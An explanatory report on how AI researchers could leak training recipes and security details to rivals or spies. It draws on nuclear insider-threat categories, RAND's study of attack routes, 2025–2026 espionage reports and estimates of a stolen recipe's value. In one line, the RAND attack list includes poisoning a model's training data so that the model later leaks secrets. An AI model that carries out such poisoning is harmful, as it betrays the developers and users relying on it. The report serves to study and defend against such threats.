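# AI researchers as passive informants: what they could reveal about training methods and security, and how much it matters

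## What is a passive insider, and what could an AI researcher tell an attacker?

A passive insider is a person with authorised access to a facility, its systems or its sensitive information who knowingly helps an attacker, but only by providing information. The term comes from nuclear security, where the typical worry is an employee who describes a plant's alarms and guard routines to people planning theft or sabotage. Researchers at a company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, could do much the same. They may be able to help a rival company or a foreign intelligence service just by talking about how the company trains its models or how it guards them, without copying a file or switching off an alarm.

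### What a design basis threat is

Nuclear regulators decide which attackers a plant must be protected against. A fence that stops vandals will not stop a trained team with explosives, and no operator can afford to be ready for an army. Regulators describe the attackers in an official document called a design basis threat, and the operator must design and test its protection system to defeat them. The document covers how many attackers there are, what they carry and what help they have from inside.

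The 2021 guide on threat assessment from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, explains how a state develops a design basis threat. Government agencies first collect intelligence and records of past incidents, discard what is not credible and describe the adversaries that remain. They then choose which of these the operator must be able to beat, weighing caution against cost. They deliberately leave out some real threats, which the IAEA calls "beyond the design basis". The IAEA expects the state to plan for these with the operator's help, so the document also divides responsibility between the operator and the government.

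The guide ends with a blank form for states to fill in. It has rows for the attackers' number, weapons, tools and willingness to die, and a row for "Insider support", where the state enters active or passive, and violent or non-violent. If the attackers have even a passive helper, the designer has to assume they might know the building's layout or its cameras' blind spots. The IAEA also tells states to protect the finished document as sensitive information, because it would give a reader a fair idea of which attacks a plant cannot defeat.

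In the United States the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, has had design basis threats in its rules since 1979. The NRC requires a plant's defences to hold against them "with high assurance". In 2005 Congress gave the commission twelve factors to consider in revising these threats, including the possibility that several employees would help in an attack. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC has held mock assaults based on the same threats, known as force-on-force exercises, since 1991. By 2028 it will hand the exercises over to the plants' operators and observe them instead.

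The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a draft rule released for public comment in June, shows how much the regulator relies on the design basis threat. The draft would remove many fixed requirements, including the minimum of ten armed responders at a reactor site. Operators could choose their own number, but they would still have to show that it can stop the design basis threat. The draft does not change the existing wording on inside help.

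### The IAEA's categories of insider

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (Nuclear Security Series No. 8-G (Rev. 1), 2020) gives the fullest definition of passive help. It defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to nuclear material, to related facilities and activities, or to sensitive information, who could commit a malicious act or make one easier. Access to information alone is enough. Insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders: access to places and systems, authority over procedures or other staff, and knowledge of how things work. An insider with only one of these can still do harm. Insiders may hold any post, and may act for money, out of conviction or revenge, or under blackmail.

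The IAEA sorts insiders by whether they know what they are doing and by how far they will go.

| Category | Aware of helping? | What the person does | If identification becomes likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | No | Falls for an attacker's trick, for example by clicking a malicious link | Does not arise |
| Passive | Yes | Provides information and takes no other part | Probably stops |
| Active, non-violent | Yes | Uses stealth or deceit: steals material, disables or ignores alarms, opens doors; may also provide information | Probably stops |
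| Active, violent | Yes | Does the same, and is willing to use force against staff | The guide gives no stopping point |

By definition, a passive insider provides information "to be used in performing a malicious act". One or more other people later use that information to steal or sabotage. The information does harm only through that later act, so it achieves nothing if the attackers never turn up or the guards stop them.

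The IAEA also expects the passive insider to be cautious, and says such a person "would likely cease involvement" once identification became highly probable. Its guide cites no cases to support this prediction. The IAEA expects the same of active, non-violent insiders, who might risk having the act noticed but not having it traced to them. If the prediction is right, a company may be able to deter informants by convincing them that investigators would trace a leak to its source, even though it cannot listen to every conversation its staff have.

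American law states the same idea more briefly. *Purpose and scope*, section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, describes an attacking force with "knowledgeable inside assistance" that may be active, "passive (e.g., provide information)", or both. Its examples of active help include disabling alarms and joining in the violence. The section uses the same wording for sabotage and for the theft of the most sensitive nuclear material. Both times, the wording is in a list of the attackers' attributes, between their training and their weapons. The regulation therefore treats the informant as one of the outside force's attributes, and it lists "an internal threat" separately.

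### Weights, secrets and recipes

An AI researcher's equivalent of a guard rota to pass on depends on what the AI company has to lose. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers little by little until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model.

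An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, use the term "algorithmic insight" for everything from ways of cleaning training data to methods of running a finished model faster. They exclude the weights, the raw data and general knowledge that is already public. One kind of algorithmic secret is a training recipe, the combination of data choices, methods and settings a company uses to train a model. It may exist as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads, so a developer can reveal it in conversation.

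Reinforcement learning from human feedback illustrates how valuable such a secret can be. A language model trained only on large amounts of text is good at continuing text but unreliable at doing what a user asks. To correct this, developers have people compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then use those predictions to train the first model to give answers people are likely to prefer. Paul Christiano and five co-authors published the core method in 2017, and it later became a standard step in turning a language model into a usable assistant.

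Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider what an adversary would have gained by obtaining the method before publication. The adversary could have used it to improve every language model it went on to train, with the benefit carrying over from each generation to the next, though it would not have had a model to run. The case is hypothetical and somewhat overstates the adversary's gain, because in 2017 hardly any language models were worth improving in this way, and publication soon gave the method to everybody.

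### Four kinds of knowledge

Of the things a researcher knows, the training recipe is the closest to the finished product. It may include which sources of text went into the training data and in what proportions, how the company filtered them, which procedure adjusted the weights and with what settings, and how the team kept a long training run from going wrong. Much of this is intricate, but some of it is simple enough that a rival could act on a single sentence. For example, the well-known published Chinchilla result, named after the model that demonstrated it, was that developers with a fixed computing budget had been making their models too large and training them on too little data.

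Model architecture is the structure that the weights fill in, such as how many layers the model has and how they pass information to one another. Nearly all large language models descend from the transformer, a design public since 2017, but companies vary it and often do not disclose how. One variation is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. This can give better results for the same amount of computation. Outsiders can sometimes infer part of an architecture from a model's outputs and speed, but an insider can tell them directly.

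Failed experiments and research plans are less obvious as secrets. Yet a researcher who knows that an idea did not work, and why, can spare someone else the cost of trying it. DeepSeek's spending gives a rough idea of how large that cost might be. The Chinese company reported $5.6 million of computing for the final training run of its V3 model, and noted that the figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite outside analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That hardware served many purposes, so the gap does not measure the cost of failed experiments, but it suggests that the final run was a small part of the total. Research plans can also save a rival money by showing what a leading laboratory thinks is worth trying next.

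All of the knowledge described so far is about how to build models, and it counts as algorithmic secrets. Security architecture information is about how to get at a model that already exists. It covers where the company stores the weights, who can access them and how it protects them. A researcher who loads a model to run an experiment learns some of this, such as which system holds the file, who must approve a request and perhaps which actions set off an alert. The researcher may know little about the rest, because other people build the defences. US law protects the equivalent knowledge about nuclear plants. The part of the Code of Federal Regulations that contains the design basis threats also governs the protection of Safeguards Information, which includes plants' physical security plans. Anyone who acquires this information must protect it, whether or not they hold a licence.

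### Information as the prize and information as a tool

Training recipes, model architectures and the results of failed experiments are valuable in themselves, because a rival laboratory that learns them can use them on its own computers without breaking into anything. Information about security architecture is useful only to a party that intends to attack, has the means to do so and acts before the defences change.

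The IAEA guide makes a version of this distinction. It separates targets, which an adversary wants to take or damage, from assets such as surveillance systems, which need protection because they protect the targets. Sensitive information can itself be a target for theft. But on a literal reading, a passive insider is someone who provides information that helps another person commit a malicious act. A researcher who tells a competitor a training recipe has already handed over the target, with no further malicious act to come, so it is debatable whether the nuclear category covers this case.

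The difference affects what a company can do after a leak. If it suspects that someone has described its access controls to an outsider, it can change them or move the weights, and the attackers must still succeed in stealing them. If a training recipe leaks, the company cannot take back what the listener has understood, and it may never find out, since there is no break-in to notice. Its main protection is that the recipe may lose value over time, as other developers discover the same technique independently or a better one replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might keep their value for years.

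How useful the information is also depends on who receives it. A training recipe is useful to someone with the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, and a description of the defences is useful to someone with skilled hackers or people willing to enter a building. A large state may have all of these, while a competing start-up probably has only the engineers.

The same remark can give away training methods or weaken security, depending on what the recipient does with it. Details of a model's architecture are valuable to a competitor, but they also help a thief who has obtained the weights work out how to run the model. An attacker may also learn from a research plan which month a valuable model will finish training.

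## How do research secrets leave a lab without any files being taken?

A researcher can recite a training recipe from memory, but not the weights of a frontier model, which take up terabytes of storage. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a file this large is "impossible to memorize or verbally transmit", whereas people can memorize an algorithm or an idea and tell it to others.

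A person can memorize a training recipe but not a model's weights. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, which makes a one-terabyte file. A thief who sends it out of the company's network at one megabyte a second, perhaps to avoid attention, needs about 11.6 days. Reading the weights aloud at one a second would take more than 31,000 years. A two-page description of the training recipe is about five kilobytes, which the same connection would carry in five thousandths of a second. The thief could also learn the two pages by heart and recite them in about six minutes, without using the network.

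The recipe can be this short because an expert at a rival lab already knows how to train a model and has the software to do it. The informant only has to explain what her own company does differently.

Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held for their RAND study thought that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A hidden microphone or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to steal an idea, though it is only a first step toward stealing a model's weights.

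### Six properties of a secret

Some secrets are far too large to convey in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic secrets by six properties. Four affect how hard a secret is to protect: its size and complexity, how many people need access to it for their work, the medium it exists in (code, documents, slides, memory), and whether outsiders can observe it in the finished product. The other two affect its value to an adversary: transferability (how easily the technique carries over to other models and hardware) and shelf life (how long it gives an advantage before others discover or surpass it).

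Research secrets vary widely in size. A small example is gradient clipping, a well-known technique from the public literature. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, and occasionally a very large adjustment can ruin the model. Gradient clipping limits the size of each adjustment. A large example is a company's complete training pipeline, the system that cleans the data, spreads the work over thousands of chips and takes the model through each stage of training. The table's entries are for a hypothetical company that had kept both secret, and they are illustrations, not RAND's ratings.

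| Property | Gradient clipping | Complete training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One sentence, or a few lines of code | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Anyone who works on the training code | Many engineers, most of whom know only their own part |
| Medium | Code, settings and memory | Code, settings, documents and the memories of several teams |
| Observability | Almost none from outside | Outsiders may infer parts from the model's speed, outputs and test results |
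| Transferability | Works in many kinds of neural network | Depends on the company's own hardware and software, though parts would work elsewhere |
| Shelf life | Useful for years, but a rival could easily think of it too | Parts go out of date as the company replaces them |

A researcher could give away gradient clipping completely in one remark. A researcher who talked about the pipeline would reveal its design, including its stages, the choices that mattered most and the problems that took months to solve, but the listener would still have to write the code.

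Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot assume that its most valuable secrets are the bulky ones that are easier to protect. They do not match protective measures to types of secret, because the same secret often exists in several media.

### Telling, being drawn out and letting slip

A researcher may disclose a secret knowingly, carelessly, or because a skilled questioner draws it out. Fear of being caught can deter only researchers who know they are doing wrong.

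Knowing disclosure is the route that fits the IAEA's definition of a passive insider, if using a stolen recipe counts as the malicious act the definition requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list payment, revenge, commitment to a cause and the wish to do someone a favour as the usual motives. They cite two American spies. Robert Hanssen wanted money, while Ana Montes's recruiters appealed to her political views. Montes, a defence intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, memorised classified material at the office and typed it up at home, so she didn't need to carry documents past the guards.

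A researcher may reveal a secret as a favour without feeling that she has betrayed her laboratory. Suppose a friend at another laboratory complains that his training runs keep failing, and she tells him how her team fixed the same problem. If she knows the answer is confidential, she has disclosed it knowingly, even if no spy is involved. Other people talk under threat, and former employees leave with years of knowledge in their heads, some of which they do not recognise as proprietary.

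Elicitation means drawing out information through conversation that seems innocent. The questioner hides their purpose and chooses topics that encourage the other person to share. For example, a stranger at a conference might wrongly claim that every leading laboratory now filters its data in a certain way. A researcher who knows better may correct him, revealing a secret without realizing that he was seeking it. Under the IAEA's categories, she is then an unwitting insider, meaning someone who is exploited without their knowledge.

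Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give several reasons why AI researchers may be easy to draw out. Their profession values open discussion, and they may not know which technical details their employer considers secret. Poster sessions exist so that strangers can ask detailed questions, and dinners and receptions lower people's guard. Elicitation also works online, in technical forums and chat groups. Better-funded adversaries can invent a research collaboration, a consulting firm or a possible buyer for the company. A sham job interview would work in a similar way, since candidates naturally want to describe the hardest problems they have solved.

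Researchers can reveal secrets without being questioned, for example by putting too much on a conference slide or discussing a training run on the phone on a train. This comes closest to the IAEA's unwitting category, but that category describes people whom an attacker exploits, and a competitor who merely happens to be in the audience has not exploited the speaker. Secrets can also leak through what is left visible in an office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 in which friendly hackers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiments concerned offices in general, not AI laboratories.

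An adversary can also turn an unwitting source into a passive insider. The adversary may first talk a researcher into a small breach that appears harmless, then explain that it was serious or even illegal and threaten to report it. If she keeps providing information after that, she does so knowingly, though unwillingly.

### How RAND studied the problem

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the most detailed account of these routes in July 2026. They extended an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights by asking which attacks in its nine categories also work against algorithmic secrets. Their main source was a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with twenty experts, ten of whom attended in person while the other ten filled in worksheets in their own time. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for real incidents.

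The experts judged which attacks were feasible for which attackers, using RAND's scale of operational capacity. The scale describes attackers by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
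| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

RAND puts insiders, such as a senior member of the research team, at OC3 alongside criminal syndicates. An insider has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but much better access, and RAND groups the two because defending against them takes a similar investment. This placement makes most sense for an insider who acts alone, but a passive insider works with somebody else. A researcher who briefs a foreign intelligence agency adds her knowledge to an operation at OC4 or OC5.

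Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining secrets. They took 38 from the earlier report and added six: elicitation, former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and planting data in a model's training set so that the model later leaks secrets. All but the last depend mainly on what people know, say or have on their screens. These routes matter little to someone stealing a terabyte of weights, which explains why the earlier report could omit them.

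The experts at the workshop consistently named human intelligence, the collection of secrets through people, as the highest-priority threat. RAND's category covers seven routes, including bribery, extortion, seduction, elicitation and placing a trained agent in a job at the company. According to the study's summary, participants also rated these threats as highly feasible for all five levels of attacker, down to the amateur with $1,000.

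That last finding is plausible, since an amateur can afford to attend a conference and buy researchers drinks. But the study's chapter on attack routes is more specific than its summary. Its examples of attacks that even the weakest adversary could carry out include two that work through people, which are learning secrets from former employees and social engineering, in which an attacker tricks staff into letting him in. The other examples are exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised software. The chapter doesn't list bribery or elicitation among these examples. An amateur might also not understand the answers he gets.

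### How much weight the study can bear

RAND's findings are expert judgments, not counts of incidents. The study gives real examples of many of the routes, mostly from government espionage and ordinary companies. These show that the methods exist, but not how often anyone has used them on AI researchers. The study also describes elicitation, which RAND considers particularly significant for algorithmic secrets, but gives no real case of it.

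The panel also included more security experts than AI researchers. RAND lists four participants under security engineering, four under security leadership and three under human intelligence attacks, but only one under AI research and one under AI safety. Security professionals are well placed to judge whether a spy could get a researcher talking, but the panel had little experience of AI research to draw on in judging whether the researcher could then convey a working technique in half an hour. The experts who stressed human intelligence were not just promoting their own speciality, though, because most of them worked in other areas.

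The scoring method limits what the ratings can show. According to the study's methods chapter, experts answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible, and the team converted the combined answers to a scale from one to five. A high score would then mean that many experts thought an attack was possible, not that it is easy or common. Readers also cannot examine the scores. The study refers them to Appendix D for the full results, but that appendix covers only compartmentalization, and none of the other four appendices has a title that suggests scores. Without the scores, nobody outside the team can tell how far elicitation ranked above bribery, for example, or how much the experts disagreed.

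These weaknesses affect the ranking of threats more than the basic claim that a person can remember and repeat a short technical idea. That claim is hardly in doubt, and it does not depend on the workshop.

### Approaches to AI staff in 2025 and 2026

News reports offer some evidence beyond RAND's, though most of it concerns attempts. An engineer in Google's AI division told *The New York Times* that a woman approached him at a New York gym in 2026. She told him she came from a little place in California, close to his own home town, and afterwards invited him to lunch not far from the hotel where he was staying. He thought something "felt off" and reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation by the news agency IANS, adds that a second person confirmed his account.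 If Google was right, she had studied his background before they met. There is no sign that she learned anything about his work.

The engineer's story matches what Eric O'Neill, who worked in counterintelligence for the FBI, describes in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). O'Neill said that a spy's approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. It may start at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app. Later warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business and requests to meet influential colleagues. O'Neill was talking about executives, but a researcher who knows a training recipe could be just as useful to a spy and probably has less protection.

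AI companies seem to take the risk seriously. IANS reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice to staff in 2026, such as avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. Ma cites figures from the data company Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's hires rose from nine to 22. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to get close to a target, had nearly doubled in a year. This is one person's estimate of suspected cases, and some of the increase may have come from employees reporting more suspicions after being warned.

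Anthropic also described the threat to investors before it listed its shares in November 2026. In its filing with the US financial regulator, quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that people using false identities had already sought jobs there. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

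ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that federal authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recorder in a conference room, allegedly to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. He has pleaded not guilty to a single count of intercepting oral communications. If the allegation is true, he thought his colleagues' conversations were worth recording. But the IAEA would class him as an active insider, because someone who plants a recorder does more than provide information. The case also involves files. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, prosecutors say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. They have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, and they say they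 are still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer.

Outsiders may also try to see or hear secrets without an employee's help. In November 2026 American prosecutors charged a Russian man over the surveillance of staff at Palantir, a technology and defence company. Durns (2026) recounts the allegations in an opinion piece, *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*. The man allegedly visited coffee shops that Palantir's employees liked and tried to photograph their screens. He also had a notebook containing ten employees' home addresses and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses, which suggests he was interested in the people as well as their screens. Palantir does not train frontier models, but AI researchers also work in coffee shops and could be watched in the same way.

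The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted about 2,900 incidents in fiscal year 2025 in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology from organisations it oversees, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. IANS notes that the figures cover defence contractors and universities with security clearances, so they show that foreign collectors are active but not how often they target AI companies. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

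None of these reports describes a researcher at a frontier developer who knowingly passed on a training recipe by word of mouth. Few may have done so, but such cases would also be the hardest to find. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage in a case involving more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents. Copying documents can leave traces on a company's systems for investigators to follow, but a conversation over dinner may leave none. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often researchers give secrets away in conversation.

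## How much does a stolen training recipe help whoever receives it?

A stolen training recipe lets its recipient build a better model with the computers it already has. Judging by published estimates of how fast training methods improve, one good technique is worth between a few weeks and three months of progress. Everything a leading laboratory learned in nine months might help as much as having two to four times as many chips. These estimates are rough, and a recipient that lacks chips, data or experienced engineers would gain less.

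### The compute multiplier

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation, so researchers often judge a technique by how much computation it saves. The compute multiplier is the factor by which a technique cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calls it the compute-equivalent gain and defines it as m when an old training method needs computation C to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only C/m.

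A technique with a multiplier of m needs only 1/m of the original computation, so it saves a share of 1 − 1/m. A multiplier of 1.3 saves about 23 percent, or roughly $230 million on a training run that would have cost $1 billion in computing. The developer could instead spend the full $1 billion and get a better model, as if it had 1.3 times as many chips.

Because developers keep improving their methods, the multiplier can also be expressed as time. If training efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a technique with multiplier m is equivalent to ln m / ln g years of progress. A multiplier of 1.3 is then equivalent to about three months (0.24 years) if efficiency grows threefold each year, or a little under two months if it grows sixfold.

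Those months reflect only progress in methods, but leading developers also use more chips each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year, on top of a threefold gain from algorithms. Together, that is fifteenfold growth a year, and at that pace the same technique moves a developer forward by only about five weeks.

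Similar arithmetic works for a whole laboratory's secrets. Suppose the recipient's methods are nine months behind the leader's and it learns everything the leader knows. Its efficiency rises by a factor of g to the power of 0.75, which is about 2.3 at threefold annual growth and 3.8 at sixfold. Faster growth therefore reduces the time a single technique saves but increases the efficiency gained by closing a nine-month lag. A single researcher seldom knows everything, so these factors are an upper limit on what one informant could provide.

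### How fast do training methods improve?

All of these results depend on the annual growth rate, which nobody can measure directly. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI and academic co-authors. They statistically analyzed results from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation. They concluded that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year.

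Epoch AI tried dozens of statistical models and found that a wide range of rates of algorithmic progress fitted the data, according to its own account of the study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Newer language models tend to use both newer methods and more computation, so it is hard to tell which made them better. The study also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, not later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

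Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the effects of methods and computation more cleanly. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then compared models within families that a developer had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of computation. Since the methods were the same, any difference in capability within a family should come from the computation.

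Their equation is C = k ln F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, and b is the quality of the methods. They used the model families to estimate k, which measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about six, so the computation a developer needed to reach the same capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

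The weak point is k, which rests on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The first two families imply annual gains of about fivefold and fourfold, while the third implies about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third but found no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range is one to fifty. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to nine.

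| Annual growth in efficiency | Source of the rate | Value of a technique with a multiplier of 1.3 | Gain from nine months of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Epoch AI, models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.9 months | 2.3 times |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 1.8 months | 3.8 times |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 1.4 months | 5.2 times |
| 50 times | Ho and colleagues, top of their range | 0.8 months | 19 times |

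The bottom of the range is a factor of one, which would mean that methods had not improved at all and nine months of secrets were worthless. Hardly anyone believes that, but the range is this wide because there is so little data.

Another well-known estimate is also about threefold a year, but it is for the falling cost of running models, not training them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked what it cost between April 2024 and November 2025 to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. For the best-value models, the price fell by a factor of five to ten a year. To isolate the effect of better techniques, they looked only at models whose weights anyone can download, because competition keeps the price of running those models close to its cost. They then divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a decline of about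 threefold a year.

*The Price of Progress* is therefore better evidence about secrets for running a model cheaply than about training recipes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the closeness of the running-cost figure to the pretraining estimate as a sign that the two agree, but this is weak support because the running-cost figure's 90 percent interval runs from 1.54 to 6.75. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a third estimate, "maybe ~4x/year", which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave in 2025. He can see private data that the academics cannot, but he offered the number as a guess.

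The latest evidence from inside a laboratory also suggests that training methods are improving rapidly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company's models have improved in pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. He attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress.

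Kaplan's data also show that an estimate based on pretraining can miss gains in capability. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Radar Digital presents them as an example of what reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, can add after pretraining. An informant who knew only how Anthropic did its reinforcement learning would have had valuable information, but the 2024 study would have assigned it no value.

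The rate may also have changed since researchers made these estimates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. By the paper's measure, the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Methods are not necessarily improving seven times faster, because more computation also lowers the loss, and Radar Digital reports that measures of capability did not speed up to match. Still, the change is a reason not to rely too heavily on averages from before 2026.

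### Small techniques and large ones

The arithmetic so far assumes that the gains from separate techniques can be multiplied together, and that a technique helps everyone equally. Training experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on both assumptions. They replaced the improvements in a small modern transformer with older methods, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had a multiplier below two. Multiplying all the individual gains together, including the gain from the transformer itself, gave 21.7, but the measured gain from the whole combination was 7.9.

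Techniques can overlap, for example when two of them fix the same weakness. A recipient who hears about five techniques, each worth a factor of 1.3 on its own, should therefore expect a combined gain of less than 3.7, the product of the five. Some of the techniques may also add little or nothing because the recipient has already found substitutes for them.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the largest gains depend on scale. The LSTM, an older kind of network that the transformer replaced, needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. They then extrapolated to the amounts of computation that developers used in 2023. At that scale, the switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla finding on model size and training data together accounted for 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct,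 measured logarithmically.

If this pattern still holds, a stolen training recipe helps most when the recipient trains at about the same scale as the company it was stolen from. A start-up with a few hundred chips might get only a small part of the claimed gain. But this extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformer had about 29 million weights, while frontier models have many thousands of times more.

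For the same reason, a company's own figure for its progress can overstate what a smaller rival would gain from its methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how developers calculate such figures and illustrates the guess with invented numbers. In the example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so it reports a gain of about 3.3. At the scale of its 2025 model, 10²⁵ operations, the new methods do only as well as the old ones would have done with 2.5 × 10²⁵. A rival whose computers are a year behind would therefore get a gain of 2.5 from the same secrets.

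Because some changes to training help much more than others, it also matters which researchers a spy meets. Someone who knows about one change as important as the transformer could be more useful than a colleague who knows about ten small ones. But changes that important are rare, and most researchers will usually know only about small ones.

### Chips, data and engineers

A stolen training recipe lets the recipient get more out of its computing power, so it is of little use to a recipient that has almost none. Suppose the leader trains with 10²⁶ operations, and the recipient has the chips for a tenth of that and methods that are nine months old. If better methods make training six times as efficient each year, the recipient is behind by a factor of 10 because of its chips and another 3.8 because of its methods, or 38 in all. Obtaining all of the leader's secrets would remove the factor of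 3.8 but leave the recipient behind by a factor of 10.

Kaplan's disclosure suggests that many organisations could obtain enough chips for a single training run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip first sold in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that speed, 30,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. That is a large purchase, but governments and big technology companies can afford it. The recipient would need more chips to run experiments and to serve the finished model to users.

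Data is harder to pass on in conversation than a method. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a researcher's blog post, argues that much of what people count as better algorithms is really better training data. To show what this data costs, it cites Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-labelled data. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, and the post's author believes most of it came from large AI developers. An informant can explain how her company chooses its data and what instructions it gives to labellers, but she cannot recite the data. The recipient still has to collect or buy its own, though it can avoid paying for kinds that turned out not to help.

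The recipient also needs people with the skill to use the recipe. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that training with large amounts of computation is a complex engineering problem, so access to chips does not guarantee a powerful model. Some of what engineers know is tacit, meaning they learned it by doing and find it hard to put into words. An engineer who has watched dozens of long training runs may sense from a wobble in a graph that a run is about to fail, but be unable to write down a rule for spotting it. Nuclear weapons design also depends on tacit knowledge.

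Reasoning models may show that a company can know about a method well before it masters it. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this method sped up progress at different companies at different times. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, although by then the basic idea had been public for about a year and Anthropic had plenty of chips and very good engineers.

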